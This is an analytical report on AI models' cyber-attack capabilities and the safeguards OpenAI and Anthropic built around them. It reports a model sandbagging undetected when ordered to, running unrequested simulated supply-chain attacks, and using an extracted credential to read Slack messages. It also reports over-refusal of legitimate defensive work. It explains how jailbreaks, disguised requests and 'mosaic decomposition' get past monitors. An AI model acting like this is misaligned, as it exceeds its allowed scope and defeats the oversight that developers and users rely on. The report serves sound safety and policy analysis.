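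| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack current software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete multi-stage attacks at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Models' rapid improvement was clearest on CyScenarioBench. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the benchmark's tasks seven months earlier, while Astra solved nine out of ten at least once and succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average. Astra was still weak at avoiding detection. Its average success rate on Irregular's evasion tasks was 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.3-Codex's 53%, although Irregular may have used different tasks for the two models.

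The most direct evidence comes from two experiments in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. They gave it source code, standard research tools and a goal, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. In one experiment, Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days in a widely used browser and combine them to run commands outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other experiment, Astra took less than 12 hours to find and exploit a flaw that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

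### Does the evidence meet the definition?

One browser and one operating system are too few to count as "many" systems. Irregular's tests covered far more targets, and Astra's successful attacks included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven tasks in the hardest category, Elite.

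The two sets of results could both be accurate, because Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and many hours on a single target. OpenAI also treats all its test results as a lower bound on a model's skill. The evidence probably justifies the Critical rating, but the evidence that Astra can find zero-days on its own is stronger than the evidence that it can do so across many hardened systems.

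A model could also hide its skill by deliberately doing badly on a test, a practice called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can do this undetected when told to. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI ordered the deception, the result doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag on its own. Sandbagging could not have produced a false Critical rating, since it only lowers scores. It matters more when a developer relies on low scores to conclude that a model is safe.

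### Supply-chain attacks in a UK simulation

OpenAI also tested whether Astra stayed within its assigned tasks. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult exploit tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Astra never tried to cheat this way, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests.

The UK AI Security Institute got a much less reassuring result when it tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people depend on, for example by taking over a widely used package. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. The environment was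 simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

Part of the difference may be skill, since a more capable model can succeed at more attacks without attempting more. But a model that stayed within the limits of its task would have completed none. The result also shows that a perfect score in one setting can guarantee little about another.

OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work at the company supports the same conclusion. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials such as passwords. In one case, it extracted a credential and used it to read workplace messages on Slack. Socket, which sells software security tools, concludes that Astra behaved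 better in the settings OpenAI tested but may not respect limits everywhere. Awareness of being in a test also appeared in Astra's reasoning more than three times as often as in GPT-5.6 Sol's, which makes Astra's good behaviour harder to interpret.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but restricted its most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers got access to them first, and OpenAI planned to extend some of them through Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access tier for defensive work. The public version is much less useful to attackers and to many defenders. It completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which a defender may need to show that a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For the kind of simulated attack that companies commission to test their defences, the rate was 7.4% for the public version and 76.9% with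 Daybreak Blue.

Even Daybreak Blue users could do little of the most sensitive work with Astra, which fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of advanced tasks such as combining exploits or bypassing a login. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an older and less capable model that OpenAI offered through a higher tier called Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards could also interrupt other customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones that had nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user might be able to review the flagged action and continue. If a company used Astra through its own software, the task would stop. OpenAI acknowledged that this was more friction than it ultimately wanted, but did not say how often it expected such interruptions.

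### Ratings after Astra

Later in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and rated both High. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and rated it Critical. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives the new model's score on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Combined with the scores in Astra's system card, this shows roughly where OpenAI has drawn the line:

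| Model | ExploitGym score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.6% | High |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22.1% | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | High |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | Critical |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Critical |

The ratings follow the scores, but OpenAI has not set a threshold on ExploitGym and says it considers all the evidence together. Its staff would therefore find it difficult to rate a future model that scored 37%.

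GPT-6 Cyber provides stronger evidence than Astra did that a model can find large numbers of vulnerabilities. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they describe researchers working with the model, so they don't show how much it could have done alone. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend access to all approved customers in that tier within weeks.

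## The safeguards released with GPT-5.3-Codex

After OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it needed safeguards against cyber misuse before releasing the model in February 2026. Someone might ask the model to search a hospital's login software for vulnerabilities and write an exploit for any it finds. That person could be a tester hired by the hospital or a criminal planning to extort it, and both might word the request the same way.

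OpenAI therefore combined training, monitoring, account penalties and identity checks. Some of these safeguards depend only on the request, while others also depend on who sent it and what else that person has asked for.

### Sorting requests by risk

OpenAI first decided that it most wanted to stop groups that run sustained campaigns of espionage, coercion or disruption, building their own tools and adapting as they go. It separates these campaigns from conventional abuse such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. It then sorted cyber requests into three categories, which it used both to train the model and to build the monitor.

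| Category | What it covers | Hospital example | What OpenAI trained the model to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational work that could also help an attacker | Explain how a published flaw in the login software works | Help fully |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by an agent, large-scale scanning | Find a new flaw and write an exploit for it | Help as far as possible without the high-risk information |
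| Harmful actions | Malware, credential theft, data theft or destruction on other people's systems | Use the exploit to copy patients' records | Refuse, or steer towards something safer |

The request about the hospital's login software is high-risk dual use. It would become a harmful action if the model broke into the hospital's systems without permission, but the model usually can't check whether the hospital has agreed.

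OpenAI doesn't describe the high-risk category quite consistently. It says in one place that it trained the model to complete dual-use requests, and in another that the model withholds high-risk information. The tester might therefore get anything from a working exploit to general advice on where to look.

### How OpenAI tested the training

As with GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI measured policy compliance on a mix of real and synthetic requests that it had kept out of the training data. The real requests reflected how people phrase things, and the synthetic ones covered dangerous requests that users seldom make. The set included ordinary chats, agent tasks, multi-turn conversations, and attack and defence scenarios based on MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Meta's team had used for CyberSecEval.

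OpenAI weighted its sample of the traffic towards requests that a classifier had already flagged, and grouped requests by similarity of meaning to find difficult or ambiguous ones. The set included both honest and forbidden requests. This sampling makes the test good for comparing models on hard cases, but a model's score is not an estimate of how often the model breaks the policy in everyday use.

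GPT-5.3-Codex followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and slightly less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking, but OpenAI says it was more helpful with legitimate cyber work. This was a reasonable tradeoff, provided that the outer safeguards caught the extra mistakes. Refusal training affects both the hospital's tester and the criminal, while account checks make it possible to treat them differently.

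### The two-tier monitor

The next layer monitored users' prompts and the model's responses and tool use. A fast classifier first checked whether the content was related to cybersecurity. If it was, a slower reasoning model determined which of the three categories it belonged to, if any. This saved money because the more expensive reasoning model ran only on content the classifier had flagged.

OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, so up to 10% might never reach the reasoning monitor. The classifier probably missed a smaller share of dangerous requests, since a request for an exploit is more obviously about security than a question about password settings. But an attacker can try to disguise a request as something unrelated to security.

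OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set of examples that security experts had labelled by hand. The set included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use. The monitor had to flag anything high-risk or harmful.

For prompts, its recall was 77.8% and its precision 37.1%. Out of 1,000 risky prompts, it would therefore flag 778 and miss 222. Those 778 correct flags would make up 37.1% of all its flags, so the total would be 778 / 0.371, or about 2,097, and about 1,319 of them would be false. The same calculation for responses gives fewer misses and more false alarms:

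| What the monitor read | Recall | Precision | Correct flags per 1,000 risky items | Misses | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 778 | 222 | About 1,319 |
| Responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 888 | 112 | About 2,797 |

OpenAI deliberately accepted that the monitor would sometimes interfere with low-risk work so that it would catch as many dangerous interactions as possible.

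The monitor could catch a risky exchange at either the prompt or the response. If its errors at the two points were independent, about 2.5% of risky exchanges would get past both checks (0.222 × 0.112). The true figure is probably higher, because a disguise that works on the prompt may also work on the response.

### Why these rates do not describe ordinary traffic

Recall is probably higher in ordinary use than on the hard set, because many malicious requests are blunt and no one has tuned them to evade the monitor. Precision is harder to predict because it depends on the share of messages that are risky as well as on the monitor.

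The published figures do not show what share of harmless prompts the monitor flags, even on the hard set. The monitor flagged 1,319 harmless prompts for every 1,000 risky prompts in the set, but the total number of harmless prompts is unknown. The monitor flagged all of them if there were only 1,319 per 1,000 risky prompts, and about 15% if there were 9,000.

Risky messages are likely to be much rarer in ordinary traffic, so precision there could be lower still, even if the monitor flagged only a tiny share of harmless messages. Users would need to know that share to judge how much the monitor would disrupt their work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for Codex users, says only that the company expects the safeguards to affect "a very small portion" of traffic.

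### Rerouting, strikes and bans

When the monitor flagged a request, OpenAI could send it to GPT-5.2, a model it considered less skilled at cyber tasks. The hospital's tester would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. At first OpenAI often rerouted whole accounts, so a flagged user lost GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programming too. The company planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

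It is uncertain how much protection rerouting gave. GPT-5.2 Thinking had performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in Irregular's tests, though it passed only seven of the 11 cyber range scenarios that both models attempted. An attacker whom OpenAI rerouted may have lost some ability to carry out long attacks but still had a capable model.

OpenAI also counted flags toward a running record of each account's risk, with strikes for repeated problems. Flagged sessions went through further automated analysis, and staff reviewed some of the most serious ones. The reviewers considered how much harm the activity could cause and what the user seemed to intend. They could warn the user, restrict access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The record might eventually distinguish the hospital's tester from the criminal, for example if the tester asked for help with a report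 on the flaw and the criminal asked how to move the patients' records.

Account penalties are harder to apply fairly when another company builds a product on the model, because OpenAI sees that company's traffic as one account even though it may come from thousands of people. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full access of this kind at launch because it would let people automate the model on a large scale. These companies can now attach an identifier for each user. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a company that does this may lose access only for the suspicious user, after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, it may lose access for everyone. A company that wants its access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support.

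### Trusted Access for Cyber

Programmers who repeatedly ran into these checks could join Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verified their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI required verification only from people who often used high-risk capabilities. Other logged-in users had those capabilities by default, subject to monitoring.

Verified users could test networks they had permission to test, look for vulnerabilities, reverse-engineer malware and study ways of avoiding detection. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), they still could not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation. Teams that needed a more permissive model could apply to a separate, invitation-only programme.

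An identity check establishes who someone is, but the model still can't verify that person's claim that a hospital agreed to a security test. A criminal with a clean record could pass the check, but he would still have something to lose because OpenAI can connect what he does to a real person. The check also makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban.

### What the red teamers found

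OpenAI ran two red-teaming campaigns against the reasoning monitor, for a total of 3,526 hours.

In the first, testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would work on six chosen requests. They spent 1,375 hours and submitted 21 attempts. Six worked on every request, or about one for every 229 hours of work, and another 14 worked on at least four of the six requests. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled teams succeeded faster, while less skilled teams spent longer and found no universal jailbreak.

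The testers in the other campaign spent 2,151 hours looking for risky content that the monitor failed to flag. They sent in 279 reports, and experts confirmed 132 as real misses, an average of one for about every 16 hours of searching. Since the testers were looking for failures, this doesn't measure the monitor's usual failure rate.

The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. It made up to 200 attempts at each request in a set OpenAI supplied, and succeeded at least once on 77.8% of the requests. (The monitor's recall on prompts is also 77.8%, apparently by coincidence.) If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was about 0.75%, and an attacker would need around 133 attempts on average. But requests surely varied, and some may have succeeded within the first few attempts.

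The two campaigns used earlier models, the last of them GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI changed the monitor and the policy during them. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results much. A bigger limitation is that the campaigns tested only the monitor, not the complete set of safeguards. In December 2025, OpenAI had described red teamers who would try to get past all its defences, as a determined attacker would. The campaigns did not do that, so they provide no evidence on how quickly OpenAI would notice and ban an attacker.

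### OpenAI's case for releasing the model

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It did not delay the release to fix the six complete jailbreaks. OpenAI argues that new jailbreaks would be hard to find, that anyone who found one would still face detection and penalties, and that the company could quickly fix any jailbreak that became public.

The claim about difficulty is the weakest. A few hundred hours of work, or 10 hours for a skilled team, would deter a casual attacker. But OpenAI designed these safeguards mainly against organised groups running long campaigns, and such a group could easily spend that much time.

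Detection is a better argument, at least for jailbreaks that need many attempts. Somebody who sends 133 versions of a request for an exploit is likely to set off the monitor many times, and OpenAI can close the account before one works. But much of the evidence for these account decisions comes from the reasoning monitor, so an attacker with a jailbreak that reliably gets past it may collect few strikes. Separate investigations into known criminal groups could still catch the attacker, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often they do.

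Quick repairs help only with jailbreaks that OpenAI hears about. Criminal groups have a strong incentive to keep theirs secret, unlike researchers who want a reward for reporting them.

OpenAI also listed remaining risks, several of which undermine its argument about detection. It acknowledged that false alarms create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem for reviewers. On the hard set, reviewers who looked at every flagged response would find about three false alarms for each real problem. OpenAI also expected that some bad actors might get trusted access, banned users might return under new identities, and experts would disagree about borderline cases.

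Releasing GPT-5.3-Codex still looks defensible, mainly because OpenAI wasn't sure that the model had High cyber capability. The safeguards made casual misuse harder and gave the company some chance of catching persistent attackers. The evidence does not support the claim that they would stop a skilled group using a model that did have High capability. OpenAI's safety advisers saw a longer internal report, which the company kept private partly because it could have helped attackers.

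### Campaigns split into harmless-looking steps

An attacker may be able to defeat every layer of safeguards at once by breaking a large campaign into small requests, each of which counts as low-risk dual use. OpenAI includes this on its list, calls it "mosaic decomposition", and describes it as under-studied.

The criminal who wants to extort the hospital could ask for a program that lists the devices on a network, then for an explanation of how the login software remembers its users, and later for a tool that copies changed files to another computer every night. The model would help fully with each request because OpenAI trained it to. Nothing in them would trigger the monitor, so the account would get no strikes and nobody would ask the criminal to verify his identity.

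OpenAI's own analysis concludes that serious cyber risk is best judged by looking at whole operations rather than single actions, but its monitor classifies content piece by piece. The account record covers a longer period but, as OpenAI describes it, is built mostly from what the monitor has flagged.

Someone who splits up a campaign in this way must already know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together, so the model provides less expertise than it would in a complete answer. It can still save the attacker a lot of work, and OpenAI counts savings of time, labour and money among the ways AI could help such operations. Reviewing a user's entire request history would catch more of these campaigns, but it would be more intrusive and probably raise more false alarms. It would also fail if the attacker spread the requests over several accounts or used another company's model for some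 of them.

### Defenders who were blocked

Programmers began complaining within days of the release. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different, and that he had found in the logs that GPT-5.2 was answering instead. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool notified users of rerouting. A bug apparently caused some of the early flags, and OpenAI seems to have fixed it. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, a developer accused the company of using false cybersecurity alarms to take the model away until people showed identification. By the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) had counted dozens of reports of false alarms on the Codex project's GitHub page. These reports show that false alarms occurred, but they can't establish how common they were.

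*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) provides better figures on refusals in general. It analysed 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them outright. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with strengthening systems against attack and 34.3% of those for analysing malware, but none for reading logs. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse if a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when students had explained that they were defending the system.

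It makes some sense for a model to ignore that explanation, because a criminal can type it too. The study therefore supports OpenAI's decision to verify users outside the conversation. But it measured how often models refused, so its rates do not apply to the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor.

Verification is less useful to a team that only discovers during an attack that it needs it. *SEC536*, from the security training organisation SANS, reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's defenders wanted leading models to analyse the attack, but the logs contained real attack commands, which the models refused to process. The team used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow down defenders during live incidents while attackers face no such limits.

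Researchers who specialise in attack techniques were divided over the restrictions. Blasting News' *IA e cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense preferred open models he could run locally. Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, complained that the restrictions were inconsistent and could change from one day to the next. Giuseppe Cali had no trouble with them, because he used AI only for the first stage of reverse engineering, not to find bugs or write exploits.

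The security researcher Joshua Saxe wants companies to make advanced cyber capabilities widely available and rely on monitoring and fast responses to abuse. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he argues that restrictions mostly hurt defenders, because open-weight models are only a few months behind and serious attackers will avoid monitored closed models. The original arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex was fairly close to what he recommends, because logged-in users had high-risk capabilities by default. His argument is weaker for a model such as Astra, whose skills attackers could not yet get from an open-weight model.

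### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

In April 2026, OpenAI responded to complaints about refusals by adding more access tiers for verified defenders. It offered defenders in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Fouad Matin saying "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The company still had to choose who got the model first, and it began with vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

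In May, OpenAI gave selected defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The model seems to have differed from the ordinary GPT-5.5 more in what it was permitted to do than in its skill. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that an updated version scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

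SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that Daybreak, a broader programme for defenders, also started in May and added the Blue and Red tiers in August. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* adds that 16 large security vendors joined as partners. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to the programme. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* lists local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, non-profits and maintainers of open-source software among those who could apply for help.

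By November, Trusted Access for Cyber had become Daybreak Access. OpenAI describes these levels:

| Access | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

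OpenAI published test results for Astra with Daybreak Blue in September, but two months later Blue users still got Astra only with standard safeguards. The company said it was working to change this. Approved users also have to switch Daybreak on, and they may still get refusals after that.

The identity checks have become much stricter for individuals, who now need a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login and is hard to copy. Requiring the key makes sense because an intruder who took over a trusted account would also get its permissions. But OpenAI warns that people who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account for good. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and support staff cannot overturn a failed verification.

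OpenAI's checks have failed at least once. After correcting a technical fault in the verification process, the company withdrew Daybreak Blue from the people affected, apologised and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval.

In February, OpenAI hoped very few users would need to join Trusted Access. Ordinary programmers may never need Daybreak, but an independent researcher who tests hospital software now has to pass all these checks and still cannot apply for fewer refusals on Astra, although a large security company can.

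## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells one model under two names, whereas OpenAI built its access tiers around several models. Claude Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic adopted this arrangement in June 2026, two months after it judged an earlier model too dangerous for general release.

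### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* reports the company's claim that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and was also better at working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to about 50 companies and organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair critical software.

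The Linux Foundation was one of them, and its head, Jim Zemlin, expected the model to help overworked programmers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of cURL, a data-transfer tool used in cars and medical devices, was not included. He said Glasswing had left out many projects the internet depends on. Stenberg also thought AI was worse at fixing flaws than at finding them, because deciding whether something is a real problem takes longer than writing the repair. A head start for defenders therefore helps a project less when it has few people to sort through the findings.

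Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries by early June. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that even 200 organisations barely make a difference to the industry, and that defenders can only keep up with attackers if everyone can check their own code.

### Does cyber skill come with coding skill?

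Withholding a model keeps it from attackers, but also from programmers who would never attack anyone. The model's developer would rather sell the coding skill without the hacking skill, if the two can be separated.

The evidence suggests that they are closely linked, because models that weren't built for security work have helped people find vulnerabilities and write better bug reports. Stenberg noticed that AI-assisted bug reports became much better in early 2026, after the release of new general-purpose models. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security company Corridor, dates the improvement to Anthropic's Opus 4.5. KIOS adds that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel with an older Claude model and a fairly simple prompt.

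Finding flaws and exploiting them are easier to tell apart. In a test that Anthropic calls OSS-Fuzz, a model has to find a vulnerability in up-to-date open-source software without any clues, then see how far it can exploit it. The top score means that the model took control of what the program does next. Anthropic reports these results for three models with their safeguards off, along with their results on the Firefox task:

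| Model | OSS-Fuzz trials in which it found a flaw | OSS-Fuzz top scores | Working Firefox exploits in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 |

The three models found flaws about equally often, but the Mythos models were much better at turning them into attacks. This gives some hope that a developer could keep a model's ability to find flaws, which defenders need most, while holding back its ability to exploit them. The result doesn't show that training can do this without making the model a worse programmer. Some Chinese developers have tried leaving offensive material out of training, but without test scores we can't tell what they gained or lost.

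Classifiers also have trouble separating the two kinds of work. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench triggered a safety refusal, after which an older model took over. Terminal-Bench tests general command-line work, so one trial in five is a lot, even though some of its tasks involve security.

### The same model for everyone and for vetted users

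Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two are the same model, with the same parameters, so Fable has all the skill that worried Anthropic in April. Protection against misuse therefore has to come from safeguards outside the model.

Classifiers handle most of that work, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). When they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal.

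The fallback removes most of the cyber skill. In tests of Fable 5.1, the September version, the classifiers fired so consistently that the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. On the Firefox task, Opus 4.8 had produced 22 working exploits, compared with 245 for Mythos 5.1. This is a much bigger drop than OpenAI achieved by rerouting users of GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. But the fallback protects against an attacker only if a classifier recognises the attack, and Anthropic did not try to disguise the requests in its similar tests of Fable 5.

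Anthropic tested disguised requests separately. Its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers. One purpose is to catch attacks spread over many requests, which OpenAI had acknowledged its own monitoring could miss. Some customers objected to the loss of privacy. DCOD's *Claude Fable 5 d'Anthropic exaspère les experts de la cyber* (2026) reports that the rule led large companies such as Microsoft to restrict their use of the model.

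### Four categories of request

Anthropic later published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories, illustrated here with requests about a hospital:

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Write ransomware to lock the patients' records | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Write an exploit for the hospital's login software | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
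| Low-risk dual use | List the hospital's systems that are visible from the internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Repair a flaw that the hospital already knows about | Allow |

Anthropic sorts requests by whether they help attackers more than defenders. It prohibits getting past antivirus software, for example, even though security teams regularly do this to test their own defences. Taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign. The biggest difference from OpenAI's approach to GPT-5.3-Codex is in how Anthropic handles high-risk work. OpenAI let logged-in users do it under monitoring, but Anthropic blocks it for everyone who uses Fable.

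Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find, because defenders benefit from knowing about them. It wanted to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that only Fable could find. This goal makes sense, but it is hard for a classifier to apply. A request to check a login page looks the same whether the page contains an obvious mistake or one that only a top expert would notice, and nobody knows which until the search is over. Which vulnerabilities should be blocked also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

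### What a wider safety margin costs

Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests, so Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose that Fable gets 100,000 requests in a day, of which 200 are harmful. A classifier gives each request a risk score and blocks everything above a cutoff, so lowering the cutoff widens the margin. None of these numbers comes from Anthropic:

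| Margin (invented figures) | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 180 | 20 | 900 |
| Wide | 194 | 6 | 2,500 |
| Very wide | 198 | 2 | 9,000 |

Moving from the narrow margin to the wide one stops 14 more harmful requests and blocks 1,600 more harmless ones, or about 114 for each harmful request stopped. The next step stops only four more and blocks another 6,500 harmless ones, or 1,625 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed request could do. A miss is more dangerous with a more skilled model, so Anthropic can reasonably accept more false blocks with Fable than with Opus. The fallback also makes each false block less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer.

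The margin also weakens many jailbreaks. Someone who rewords a request just enough to get past the classifier may only get help with something that is probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in this minor category. More serious jailbreaks would unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and the most serious would unlock a class of harmful behaviours.

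### The complaints about Fable 5

Security specialists immediately found that the safeguards affected benign requests. DCOD reports that Fable 5 rejected a request for a legitimate encryption function, and that pasting in the URL of a technology news article triggered the safeguards. CSO reports that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute saw Fable 5 pass routine incident response and basic forensics work to the older model. Anthropic's own list classes incident response and security news as benign, so by the company's own standard these blocks were mistakes.

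Anthropic says the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average is a poor guide to how often they affect people who work in security. If 3% of all sessions involved security, the classifiers could block every one of them and still affect fewer than 5% of sessions overall.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, defends the arrangement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic would never have offered the public an unrestricted Mythos, so the realistic alternative to Fable was Opus. A user who gets Opus for 5% of requests is better off than one who gets it for all of them. That is a good answer for most programmers, but it is less persuasive for a security specialist whose requests nearly all fall back to Opus, because for that work Fable 5 was little more than Opus 4.8 at twice the list price.

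### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed a way to check nationality.

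According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of these, it also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. It tested less capable models on the same vulnerabilities, and several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin and allowed nothing beyond routine defensive work.

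If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. But the account comes from the company whose product the government had stopped. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Weaker models could find those flaws, but the technique might still have worked on harder ones.

Anthropic considered the weakness minor, but worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says the US government's CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

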